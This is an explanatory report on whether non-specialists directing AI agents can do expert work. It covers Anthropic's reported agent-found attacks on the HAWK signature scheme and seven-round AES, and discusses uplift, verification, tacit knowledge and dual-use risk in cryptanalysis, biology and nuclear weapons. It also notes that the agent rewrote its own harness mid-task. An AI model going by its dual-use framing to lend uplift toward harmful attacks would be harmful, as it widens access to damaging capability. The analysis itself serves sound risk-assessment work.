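# When non-specialists direct AI agents in expert technical fields: the evidence and the dual-use debate

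## What the claim is, and the ideas needed to judge it

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, search and files. People now use agents to do technical work in fields where they have no training, and some of that work has produced new results, notably in cryptography and scientific computing. In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. Agents running its model Claude Mythos Preview had found and tested the attack in about 60 hours. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the researcher who directed the agents came from theoretical computer science and did not specialise in lattice-based cryptography, the branch of cryptography HAWK belongs to.

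A case like this can easily lead people to accept three separate claims at once: that agents can do expert work, that someone without training in a field can direct them to do it, and that many people, some of them malicious, therefore gain an ability that used to be scarce. This last development is usually called capability diffusion. None of the three claims follows from the others, and evidence that would settle one can leave the others unresolved.

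### What each claim would need

One piece of expert work by an agent is enough to show that agents can do such work, no matter who directed the agent, as long as the work passes an independent check. An independent check is a test that does not rely on the judgement of the person or model that produced the work. One success does not show how often attempts succeed.

Showing that a non-specialist can direct the work takes much more evidence. Somebody has to record what the person contributed, such as choosing the problem, setting up the software, noticing when the agent had gone wrong or recognising a result. Failed attempts have to be recorded too, since people rarely write them up. Ideally, specialists would direct the same agent on the same problem, because otherwise nobody can tell how much a specialist would have added.

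Scientific computing shows how hard it can be to say who counts as a non-specialist. It means writing programs that solve a science's equations numerically, usually because nobody can solve them on paper. A typical example is a Boltzmann solver, which models light and matter in the early universe to predict the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes directing an agent to write such a solver although cosmology is not his core field. He told the agent to aim for 0.1% agreement with an existing program, because the field's two standard programs agree with each other to about that level. The target was sensible, and choosing it took some knowledge of cosmology.

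Capability diffusion is a claim about a population, so no single project can establish it. Whether it is true depends on who can get the agents and at what price (the HAWK attack cost roughly $100,000 in model use), how reliably ordinary users succeed, whether developers' safeguards stop malicious users, and what these people could already do without agents. Records of actual misuse would be direct evidence. A success by an employee of an AI developer, with outside academics available to confirm the finding, is weak evidence about any of these factors.

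### Distance from the field

A non-specialist is anyone without training in the field where the work is done, whatever their skill elsewhere. The term covers a wide range of people, and much confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one group. The table lists four levels, with an example of each for the task of attacking a lattice-based signature scheme.

| Rung | Training | Example |
|---|---|---|
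| Novice | Little or no relevant technical training | A history student |
| Technically trained outsider | Technical training in an unrelated field | A chemical engineer |
| Adjacent specialist | Training in a nearby field | A theoretical computer scientist |
| Specialist | Training in the field itself | A cryptographer who works on lattices |

The HAWK operator was an adjacent specialist. Mishra-Sharma, who says he has a high-level familiarity with the science and its tools, is on about the same rung. Published reports are often vaguer. The announcement of the HAWK attack also describes a second attack, on a weakened version of the cipher AES, for which Anthropic discloses only that its researchers are not experts in cryptography. That description fits any of the lower three rungs.

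An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, suggests why the difference matters. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, had three groups of employees plan and then write an article for the company's website: web analysts, who do this as part of their job; marketing specialists, who work in a related function; and technologists (data scientists and software developers), whose work is unrelated. The researchers gave some participants, chosen at random, a generative AI tool built for the firm. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, report that with the tool, both the marketing specialists and the technologists planned articles about as well as the web analysts did. The marketing specialists also matched the analysts at writing the articles, but the technologists fell short even with the tool. Interviews suggested that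 this was because the technologists edited the AI's drafts as though they were technical documentation and cut material that the article needed. One data scientist said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'"

The experiment covered marketing copy at one firm and used a writing tool, not an agent, so it cannot show where the wall is in cryptanalysis. Bojinov, who worked on it, and Candelon expect the wall to move as models improve. The same tool closed the gap for near outsiders but not for distant ones, and that pattern does carry over.

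The benefit of AI also doesn't simply shrink with distance from the user's own field. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of AI and biological risk, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Experts from adjacent fields may use AI to fill a gap in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. These claims are plausible, but they are more conjecture than measurement. If they are right, an adjacent specialist's success is poor evidence of what novices can do, and a trial in which novices failed does not rule out risk from adjacent specialists. Chan and colleagues want evaluators to report results separately for each level of expertise.

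### The model and its harness

A language model by itself reads text and continues it. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, lets it carry out tasks. When the model's output contains a request to run a program or search the literature, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. Shurui Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, gives the common definition, agent = model + harness. Besides tools, a harness may include a workspace for files, memory that lasts across sessions, written instructions, and a way to divide work among several agents. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a policy framework from the United Nations University, also uses "harness" in this sense.

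The harness can determine whether an attempt succeeds. Liu reports that GPT-5.5 Pro, in its ordinary web interface at the strongest setting, produced a wrong proof for a problem about algebraic groups, while GPT-5.5 in a harness named Rethlas produced a correct one in 44 minutes. Rethlas pairs an agent that writes proofs with another that checks them without seeing how the first arrived at them. Liu says that Rethlas is one of his own group's systems and that a chat interface is already a modest harness. He also chose the examples, so this compares two harnesses on a problem favourable to Rethlas. The comparison still supports the rule in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together.

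The instructions in Rethlas encode working habits of mathematicians, such as trying toy examples first and looking for counterexamples. Someone who ran it without knowing any mathematics would therefore be relying on mathematicians' expertise. A report that a non-specialist directed an agent is incomplete without an account of who built the harness and what they put into it.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise have. Suppose 30% of a group complete a task with an agent, and 25% of a similar group complete it with a search engine and textbooks. The uplift is five percentage points, which can't be calculated from the 30% alone.

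Definitions of "uplift" vary widely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors. The paper reasonably avoids "uplift" as a main label, because the word presupposes an improvement and AI may have no effect or a negative one. It instead offers a template for claims that names the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and, after the words "compared with", the alternative.

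The kinds of evidence differ mainly in how they handle that alternative. A benchmark scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. It involves no users, so it gives little evidence of what people can do with the model. A randomised trial assigns people by chance to work with or without AI, which lets researchers attribute a difference in results to the AI, but only for those people, that task and that model. A case report usually has no comparison. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years before the agents found the flaw, which is impressive, but the case doesn't show what the same researcher would have achieved with a library and a colleague's help.

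Even in a trial, a fair comparison is hard to make. Control groups in studies of chemical and biological risk generally get ordinary internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for such studies, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can consult a commercial chatbot after hours. When people in the control group use AI in these ways, the trial tends to hide a real benefit. But comparing a newly released model with a control group that has no AI at all will exaggerate what it adds to the models people already have.

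### Tacit knowledge and dual use

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. In biology it includes manual laboratory skills, and Chan and colleagues count it among the main barriers that remain for non-experts with AI, though they also cite researchers who think the barrier is overstated. Cryptanalysis and scientific computing need no such manual skills because all the work happens on a computer, but they do need tacit judgement about which idea deserves another week or which number looks wrong. Mishra-Sharma's agent spent hours chasing bugs that, he writes, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. The technologists at IG also lacked this kind of judgement, which is why checking matters so much when a non-specialist is in charge.

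Dual-use work is work that people can use for beneficial or harmful ends. Chan and colleagues point out that the materials and methods of biological weapons overlap heavily with those of ordinary research, which makes the two hard to tell apart from outside. Cryptanalysis is unusually dual-use because a person needs exactly the same discovery to repair a scheme as to exploit it.

### Enough cryptography to follow the cases

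A cipher uses a secret number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a symmetric cipher such as AES, which protects much of the world's internet traffic, the sender and receiver share one key. A digital signature proves who sent something. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can use the public key to check it. An attacker who works out the private key can sign anything in its owner's name.

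Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in such schemes. To find them, researchers have for some years trained neural networks on samples of scrambled data. Saarinen (2026), in *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, distinguishes this practice from what he calls AI cryptanalysis, in which language models analyze the algorithm itself and devise attacks on it. The cases discussed here are AI cryptanalysis.

Cryptographers measure the work an attack takes in bits of security, where n bits means about 2^n operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. For a small version of HAWK, Anthropic puts the expected work of recovering a key at 2^64 operations before its attack and 2^38 after it, a reduction by a factor of 2^26, or about 67 million. At a billion operations per second, 2^64 operations would take about 585 years and 2^38 less than five minutes. These times are only a guide, because an operation is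 not a fixed unit of time. The attack took a few hours on one server, according to the technical paper on it, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026).

Anthropic describes the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, which means halving the number of bits and so reducing the work to its square root. This is easily misread as halving the work, which would remove only one bit. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had already calculated that an attacker who knew a suitable hidden symmetry in HAWK would gain at least a square-root reduction. Calling a scheme "broken" can also mislead if it ignores how much work remains. Cryptographers count any method that takes less work than the best known one as an attack, whether or not it is feasible. For HAWK-512, a larger version, Straznickas and Weis lower the estimated work from 2^150 to 2^108 operations. That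 is an enormous saving, but a machine doing a billion billion operations per second would still need around ten million years.

The same goes for reduced-round ciphers. AES scrambles data by repeatedly applying one procedure, called a round. The version with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. Researchers deliberately attack versions with fewer rounds to learn how much security margin the full cipher has. Anthropic's AES result concerns seven rounds and assumes an attacker who can have 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted. It is a normal research result and doesn't endanger anyone's data.

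All this happens in the open because designers have no other way to earn trust. They can often prove that breaking a scheme is as hard as solving some mathematical problem, but the problem's difficulty remains a conjecture, and confidence in it grows as capable people try to solve it and fail. The US standards agency NIST has been running a public competition for post-quantum signatures, which are meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In December 2025, Yi-Kai Liu wrote to the competition's mailing list on NIST's behalf to encourage attempts to break the candidates, which then included HAWK (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). He noted that earlier attacks had helped NIST choose between schemes and correct design mistakes in the ones it adopted. Attacks sometimes eliminate a candidate altogether. Researchers broke one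 called SIKE in an hour on a laptop, and HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic's announcement.

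## Why agents might replace domain training, and why they might not

### Expert work in five steps

A technical project has five steps: choosing a problem, learning what others have tried, carrying out the work, checking the result, and judging what the result is worth. People trained in the field can do all five. An outsider can often choose a problem, because many fields publish their open problems. NIST's signature competition, for example, is in effect a list of schemes to attack. But the outsider hasn't read the literature, can't do the work, and may be unable to tell a correct result from a plausible wrong one.

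An agent can search and read the literature and write the programs or proofs. Where an easy independent check exists, the outsider doesn't have to judge correctness either. The outsider still has to judge whether the work is worthwhile. People will probably keep that task longest, since no test settles it and the answer depends on what people want. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, likewise expect human work to move towards setting goals and verifying what machines produce. This is a forecast, and models may get better at judging worth too.

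The numbers in the table are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Each is the chance that an outsider succeeds at one step. Multiplying them gives the chance of succeeding at all four, assuming the steps are independent. The table leaves out judging a result's worth, because a correct result stays correct even if its finder misjudges its importance.

| Step | Alone | With an agent | With an agent and a reliable check |
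|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Knowing the literature | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Carrying out the work | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking the result | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| All four | 0.0027 | about 0.12 | about 0.38 |

Working alone, the outsider succeeds about once in 370 attempts. Using the agent raises that to about one in eight, and adding the reliable check raises it to better than one in three. Without the agent, the same check would raise the chance of success only from 0.3% to 0.9%. A better agent can't make up for poor checking. If the agent did its part perfectly but checking stayed at 0.3, the outsider would still succeed only 27% of the time.

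Economists call this pattern O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Michael Kremer's 1993 model, the failure of any one step ruins the whole product. David Autor argued in 2015, in a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), that when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. For an outsider using an agent, the main remaining step is checking the agent's work.

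### Where checking is cheap

Under this model, therefore, capability should spread first where people can check results quickly and without specialist judgement. If an attack recovers the key of a small version of a scheme, for example, anyone can run it and see whether the key works. The attack on seven-round AES needs far too much data for anyone to run, so checking it takes hours of human work on the argument itself. Formal proofs fall in between. A proof-checking program can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but someone who understands the subject has to confirm that the statement is the intended one.

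Software security is another field where results are easy to check. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) points out that an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, is hard to build, but testing whether it works is usually easy and unambiguous. An agent can therefore keep trying until the test succeeds.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model such retries in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. In their model, a firm hands a run of consecutive steps to AI, checks only the final output, and repeats the run until it succeeds. The expected checking time is the time for one check divided by the chance that a run succeeds. If that chance is 5%, the expected total is 200 minutes when each check takes ten minutes, and 800 hours when each check takes a specialist a 40-hour week.

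Because one check covers the whole run, the firm may save time by giving AI a step that a human does better. In one numerical example, a firm that assigns each of three steps separately to a human or AI, whichever takes less time, spends 35.4 units of time. Giving all three to AI takes 15.6 units, although AI succeeds at one of them in only 30% of attempts. This suggests that an outsider could use an agent for long stretches of work without being able to follow the intermediate steps.

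However, the worker in this model always recognises a failed run, and an outsider might not. Suppose a check accepts 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones. If the agent is right half the time, 95% of the accepted results are correct, but if it is right only 5% of the time, half of them are wrong. An outsider who keeps rerunning a weak agent with an imperfect check will therefore accept many wrong results along with the correct ones.

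Catalini and colleagues classify work by these same two costs, automating a task and verifying the outcome. Work for which both are low falls in the Safe Industrial Zone. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls in the Runaway Risk Zone, which they expect to grow because computing is getting cheaper while human attention is not. Outsiders can produce plenty of work in this second zone, but nobody has good reason to rely on it. Catalini and colleagues also worry that automating junior work will leave fewer people able to verify in the future, since experts acquire their skill by doing that work.

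There is still little direct evidence for the prediction. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a study from the evaluation group METR, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) noticed that agents struggled in settings without clear feedback. This is consistent with the prediction, but today's agents are far more capable than the ones they examined.

### When the steps affect one another

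The multiplication in the example assumes that the steps are independent. This is the model's weakest point, because a person's lack of training affects several steps at once. Suppose half of a group has a 0.8 chance of success at each of two steps, and the other half has a 0.2 chance. The average at each step is 0.5, and multiplying those averages gives a 25% chance of getting through both. But 34% of the group will succeed, and about 94% of those successes will come from the more skilled half. An average over "non-specialists" can therefore hide that nearly all the successes come from specialists in adjacent fields.

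*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a small error rate compounds over a long task. At 99% reliability per step, an agent gets through a hundred dependent steps only 37% of the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a similar model, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks.

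Ord offered a constant failure rate as a baseline, and in 2026 he concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that curves of average success against task length can't establish this. If some long tasks are easy for an agent and others are nearly impossible, average success falls slowly with length, just as it would if the agent became less likely to fail as it worked. In repeated runs of the same tasks, Zhao found no model whose failure rate clearly declines. For five leading models in one of METR's data releases, the runs are evidence against a constant or falling rate, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm. Compounding errors would explain a rising rate, but so would tasks whose difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs.

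Success also depends heavily on the task itself. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, a model's runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs had been independent. This affects how much retrying helps. In the worked example, the agent has a 0.5 chance of carrying out the work. Three attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success if the agent succeeds on half of its attempts at any problem, but only 50% if it can solve half of all problems and never solves the rest. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and an outsider may have no way of telling whether the agent could eventually solve a problem it keeps failing.

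The most important dependence is between doing the work and checking it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model is more likely to make mistakes when its earlier mistakes are still in the text it is working from. Asking the model to verify its own work didn't fully fix the problem. Hiding older parts of the text helped, but that only works for tasks in which the model doesn't need them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) identifies a related weakness in existing harnesses, which don't separate carrying out a task from deciding that it is complete, and proposes separate audits along the way.

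A second model may not be enough as a checker because, as Catalini and colleagues warn, AI systems can share blind spots. The 0.95 in the example is too high for a checker that makes the same mistakes as the agent, even if it is good at catching other people's errors. Running an attack to see whether it recovers a key avoids this problem.

### Tacit knowledge as a barrier

The main case against the five-step argument comes from studies of weapons programmes, which treat tacit knowledge as the hardest part of expertise to acquire.

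In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if a generation of bomb designers retired without successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. Much of their evidence comes from attempts to copy it. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, their newspaper summary of the research, Soviet designers still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to make the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although British scientists had worked on the American project.

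The Soviet comparison is imperfect because the country also had to produce plutonium after a ruinous war. MacKenzie and Spinardi also conceded that people willing to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, similarly concluded that a biological weapons programme can gather the necessary information and experts and still fail. She discusses her interviews with former weapons scientists in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. At one new Soviet institute, leading virologists spent about five years learning weapons work, even with experienced colleagues to train them. American scientists, who had started from scratch, told her they had needed about two decades. A former Soviet scientist first assured her that a terrorist group could easily make a biological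 weapon. When she asked him to go through the stages one by one, he kept thinking of more things the group would have to know and began to doubt his answer. Experts forget how much they know, so there is reason to be cautious when one says that an agent left the human with little to do.

She also tells a story from physics. During the Cold War, Soviet laboratories reported such good measurements of the quality of sapphire that Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. A visiting Russian scientist later showed British colleagues the trick, which was to grease the thread holding the sapphire with oil from human skin. Even after watching this, the British team took about a year to match the results.

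People have already argued over whether synthetic biology can remove the need for such skill. The field aims to make organisms easier to engineer, partly by building them from standard genetic parts. In 2009 Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and colleagues described it as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge in bioengineering", and warned that it would weaken a barrier to biological weapons. Others call this reduced need for skill "deskilling".

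Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, replied that standard parts don't make skill unnecessary. Most people can't build an aeroplane, even though its parts are well understood. One participant in a student competition for engineering organisms had planned to learn laboratory work but gave up after a few weeks because there wasn't time to learn the basics. Experienced members of an amateur biology group said they had needed weeks just to learn to use a pipette properly.

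They also noticed that if synthetic biology still needs tacit knowledge, it is less dangerous than people fear but also less revolutionary than its promoters promise. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) argues that institutions brought up or ignored tacit knowledge depending on which suited their goals. AI companies have a similar interest, since claiming that a model replaces experts advertises its abilities as well as warning of its risks.

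The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge, and agents don't affect them all equally. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but haven't, like the tip about skin oil. Agents may be able to supply much of it. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study in which language models troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested, drawing on knowledge that virologists consider rare.

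Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as whatever the British team spent that year practising. An agent can describe a movement but can't practise it for the user. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI has so far helped mainly with digital rather than physical tasks.

Collective tacit knowledge develops when specialists from different disciplines work together, and the effect of agents on it is harder to predict. Ciocarlie and colleagues argue that a single agent can combine knowledge of operating systems, compilers and cryptographic protocols that would normally take several people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more sceptical. According to a summary of her views by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, new tools, including AI, require new expertise.

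### Work done wholly on a computer

Defenders of the five-step argument can reply that much of this evidence is about manual skill, materials and living organisms. A program usually behaves the same way on a second machine, whereas a biologist's procedure may fail in another laboratory because of something as small as a difference in the water. An agent's harness can record every command, so others can repeat a success exactly. Failed experiments can also set researchers back weeks or months, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, while an agent can often rerun a failed program within minutes.

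The nuclear case suggests a limit to this reply. By the 1990s, American weapons laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, but the designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that the programs hadn't removed the need for human judgement. The designers also worked on computers, but they had no easy way to check a design, because the only full test was a nuclear explosion.

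When results are easy to check, an outsider can to some extent replace judgement with money. A specialist who can spot the promising ideas early avoids paying to pursue the others, while an outsider can have agents pursue all of them and keep whatever passes. Few people could afford what the HAWK attack cost, so money may limit who can do such work as much as training does. Trying everything also fails when there are too many possible approaches, which makes a specialist's judgement about which ones to pursue extremely valuable.

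### Why more capability need not mean more harm

Even if agents spread expert ability widely, harm won't necessarily increase. Someone still has to want to cause harm, have the resources, act on the result, and get past existing defences.

Intent is the hardest of these to measure. Jefferson and colleagues counted three confirmed terrorist attempts to use biological agents against people, all small. One was by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had a well-equipped laboratory but failed to make anyone ill with a biological agent. These cases are reassuring only if the main obstacle was a lack of interest in mass casualties. If it was a lack of skill, we can infer little from them about what similar groups would do with better help. Making an attack easier could also attract people who would not otherwise have considered one.

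Turning a finding into a physical weapon also takes much more than knowledge. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists what a country needs for a nuclear bomb, including fissile material, money, processing plants, a test site, and institutions able to manage the construction. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) makes the same point about biology, where access to information is one part of a longer chain, but it assessed much weaker models. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems matched or exceeded experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, yet the effect on risk remained very uncertain, partly because of the material barriers.

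Computer attacks require fewer physical steps than biological ones, so a working exploit is much closer to causing harm than a biological design. The risk from cryptanalysis depends on the attack. A criminal gains nothing from breaking a scheme that nobody uses, or from an attack that needs an impossible amount of data, but anyone with a practical attack on a widely used signature scheme could forge signatures immediately.

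The same help benefits some people more than others. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to gain mostly information and troubleshooting, but to remain limited by what they can physically do. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to act on the information. Insiders already have access that lets them bypass some checks. States gain less in relative terms because they already have experts, but even a modest improvement to a large programme could matter more than a big boost to one with no chance of success.

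Defenders can use agents too. Ciocarlie and colleagues describe 16 security problems where expertise is often scarce or labour too expensive, such as finding flaws in old software and translating it into safer programming languages. They argue that agents could make many of these defences affordable, but they don't measure whether defenders gain more from agents than attackers do.

Whether attackers or defenders benefit more may depend on timing. A defender who learns of a flaw has to repair every affected system, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired system. A developer can try to give defenders a head start by restricting access to its strongest model, but this isn't possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

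## Cryptanalysis directed by people who were not cryptographers

The two attacks that Anthropic published on 28 July 2026 are a useful comparison for judging whether outsiders with agents do best where results are easy to check. Claude Mythos Preview produced both, each in about a week and with roughly $100,000 in model use, and neither operator specialised in the relevant kind of cryptography. Anyone with a large server can check the attack on HAWK by running it to see whether it recovers a key, but the attack on seven-round AES can't be checked this way because no one can run it.

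These case reports all come from Anthropic, which chose to publish the strongest attacks it had found, so they don't show how often such attempts succeed. But they are unusually well documented. Anthropic released a technical paper and code for each, and for AES it also published messages its researcher sent to the agents.

### HAWK

HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard. It signs and verifies quickly, produces signatures of just 555 bytes, and needs only whole-number arithmetic. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists it among the nine schemes still in the competition that May, and it was the only one based on lattices.

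Researchers already had some idea of where a weakness might be. Van Gent and Pulles had worked out what an attacker could do with a suitable hidden symmetry, but nobody knew of one in HAWK that an attacker could find. When NIST advanced the scheme, it asked for more study of the number systems HAWK uses, and the agents found a usable symmetry in them.

The technical paper has two authors, Zygimantas Straznickas and Stephen Weis, and Anthropic doesn't say which of them was the operator, the theoretical computer scientist who was not a lattice expert. Weis has a background in cryptography. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Stephen Weis* records a 2006 doctorate from MIT, with a dissertation partly on cryptography, under Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of the RSA cryptosystem. USENIX's *Steve Weis, Software Engineer, Facebook*, a speaker biography, lists later work on Google's two-step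 verification and a cryptographic library. The operator was therefore either Weis, a cryptographer working outside his own branch, or Straznickas, who had a cryptographer as co-author. The operator may well not have been a lattice specialist, but it would be wrong to say that the team had no cryptographer.

Anthropic says the operator's input amounted to project management, such as advising the agents how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Straznickas and Weis describe their contribution as mainly directing, organising and verifying the AI's work. Somebody also had to choose HAWK, and Anthropic doesn't explain the choice. HAWK was a good target because recent theory pointed towards an attack, NIST had asked for more scrutiny, and the designers had published a small version, HAWK-256, for people to try to break.

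The agents read the literature, did most of the mathematics, ran experiments and wrote a program to test the finished attack. The 60 hours of work included verification. They nearly lost the main idea when one agent rejected it as infeasible, but a second agent, also investigating it, found a way to make it work. The two exchanged messages until they agreed. In a human research group, a supervisor might have had to save the idea.

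### What half the key strength means

The result roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. The table gives Straznickas and Weis's published estimates of the number of operations needed to recover a key for each of the two full-size versions.

| Version | Before the attack | After, proven upper limit | After, heuristic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 | about 2^81 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 | about 2^147 |

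Only the last column comes close to halving the exponent. The attack roughly halves the size of the hardest mathematical problem an attacker has to solve, and the work grows exponentially with that size. But Straznickas and Weis could prove only that an attacker on HAWK-512 needs to solve such problems at most about 2^22 times, while the designers' figure of 2^150 assumes 2^9 times. Using the higher count makes the improvement look smaller. The last column follows the designers' own method of estimation, which rests on unproven assumptions.

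The difference between the last two columns could matter a great deal. At a billion billion operations per second, 2^81 operations would take about a month, while 2^108 would take ten million years. A real attack, which Straznickas and Weis have not attempted, would take longer because the estimate leaves out the time needed to access memory.

The figures for HAWK-256 differ between documents. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an article on a website about post-quantum security, notes that Anthropic's announcement gives a drop from 2^64 to 2^38, while the technical paper gives 2^62 to 2^38 under one way of counting and 2^74 to 2^52 under another. The paper's figures are for solving the hardest problem once. The drop is between 22 and 26 bits in all three cases.

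Even an impractical attack on the full-size versions was enough to end HAWK's candidacy. The Hacker News reports that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme because simple fixes, such as doubling the parameters, would have made it uncompetitive. According to Qtonic Quantum, a company that blogs about post-quantum standards, a participant on NIST's mailing list had pointed out that the key and signature of the largest HAWK version together took up about as much space as those of ML-DSA-44, which NIST has already standardised. Users who needed the larger HAWK for security would therefore have saved little or no space by choosing it over ML-DSA-44.

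### Seven-round AES

Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini wrote the second paper. Anthropic says only that they are not experts in cryptography, but *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a blog post explaining the result, notes that both have long records in security research. They are therefore specialists in an adjacent field, or close to it.

The first runs failed. Claude reported that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* calls this the correct answer. The researcher in charge replied that models tend to give up on such problems and need pushing. Claude then rewrote the harness to ask for new ideas and found some that helped in attacking six rounds of AES. The researcher suggested trying seven rounds.

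According to Anthropic, the researcher sent only three substantive messages over the next three days, telling the agents to ignore easy results, stay with AES and look for something worth publishing. None of the messages contained any cryptography. The central idea appeared after those three days, and the agents spent a few more days refining it. By then the model had produced about a billion tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate.

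Matthew Green, a cryptographer who writes the blog Cryptography Engineering, finds this funny. In his view, the researchers simply told the model to get results and kept it working until it did. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* gives them more credit, because they chose the problem, built the harness, turned down easier targets and checked the claims.

These accounts are compatible. The agents did the reading and the technical work, while people made the choices and did most of the checking. The messages also conveyed a judgement that an improvement on seven rounds would be worth having and that it was too early to stop. That judgement required experience of research, though not necessarily of ciphers. A specialist might even have agreed with the model and given up.

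The best previous attack with the same data requirement, published in 2013, needed about 2^99 operations. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini reduce this to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how they count. Anthropic's figure of 200 to 800 times faster comes from this comparison.

The attacker still needs 2^105 chosen messages encrypted under one key. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* estimates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that the data remains the bottleneck, so the main attack is no improvement by the common measure, which takes the largest of the data, time and memory requirements. They also describe a variant that balances the three requirements and lowers the best figure by that measure from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about six and a half.

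### Running one attack and arguing for the other

Checking whether the HAWK attack recovers keys is easy, and someone who knows nothing about lattices can understand the test. After recovering a key, the program signs a message with it and uses the HAWK designers' software to confirm that the signature is valid. Straznickas and Weis attacked two HAWK-256 keys made with the designers' software, and every attempt succeeded. The Hacker News gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

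The test doesn't cover everything in the paper, because the program takes shortcuts that the mathematical proof doesn't and works only on HAWK-256. The claims about the full-size versions therefore depend on people checking the proof. HAWK's designers reviewed the work, and Daniel Apon, a participant on NIST's mailing list, wrote within hours of the announcement that the result checked out for him.

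Running the program also can't show which ideas are new. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them credit earlier work properly, which they say is harder with AI assistance. Saarinen says the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. A lattice specialist would probably have recognised them, but an operator from outside the field may not be able to tell an agent's own idea from one it found in the literature.

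For AES, Nasr and Carlini had to assemble a case from partial tests:

- They ran the complete attack on a miniature cipher modelled on AES, with a 24-bit key, and recovered all eight keys they tried.
- On real seven-round AES they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but only by using their knowledge of each key to skip the two steps that nobody could carry out at full scale.
- For one key, they tried all 4.3 billion possible values of one part of it, and only the correct value produced a match.
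- They timed pieces of the old and new attacks on the same computer. This implied a speedup of about 360 times over the 2013 attack as published, and about 115 times once they gave the old attack the same programming improvements.

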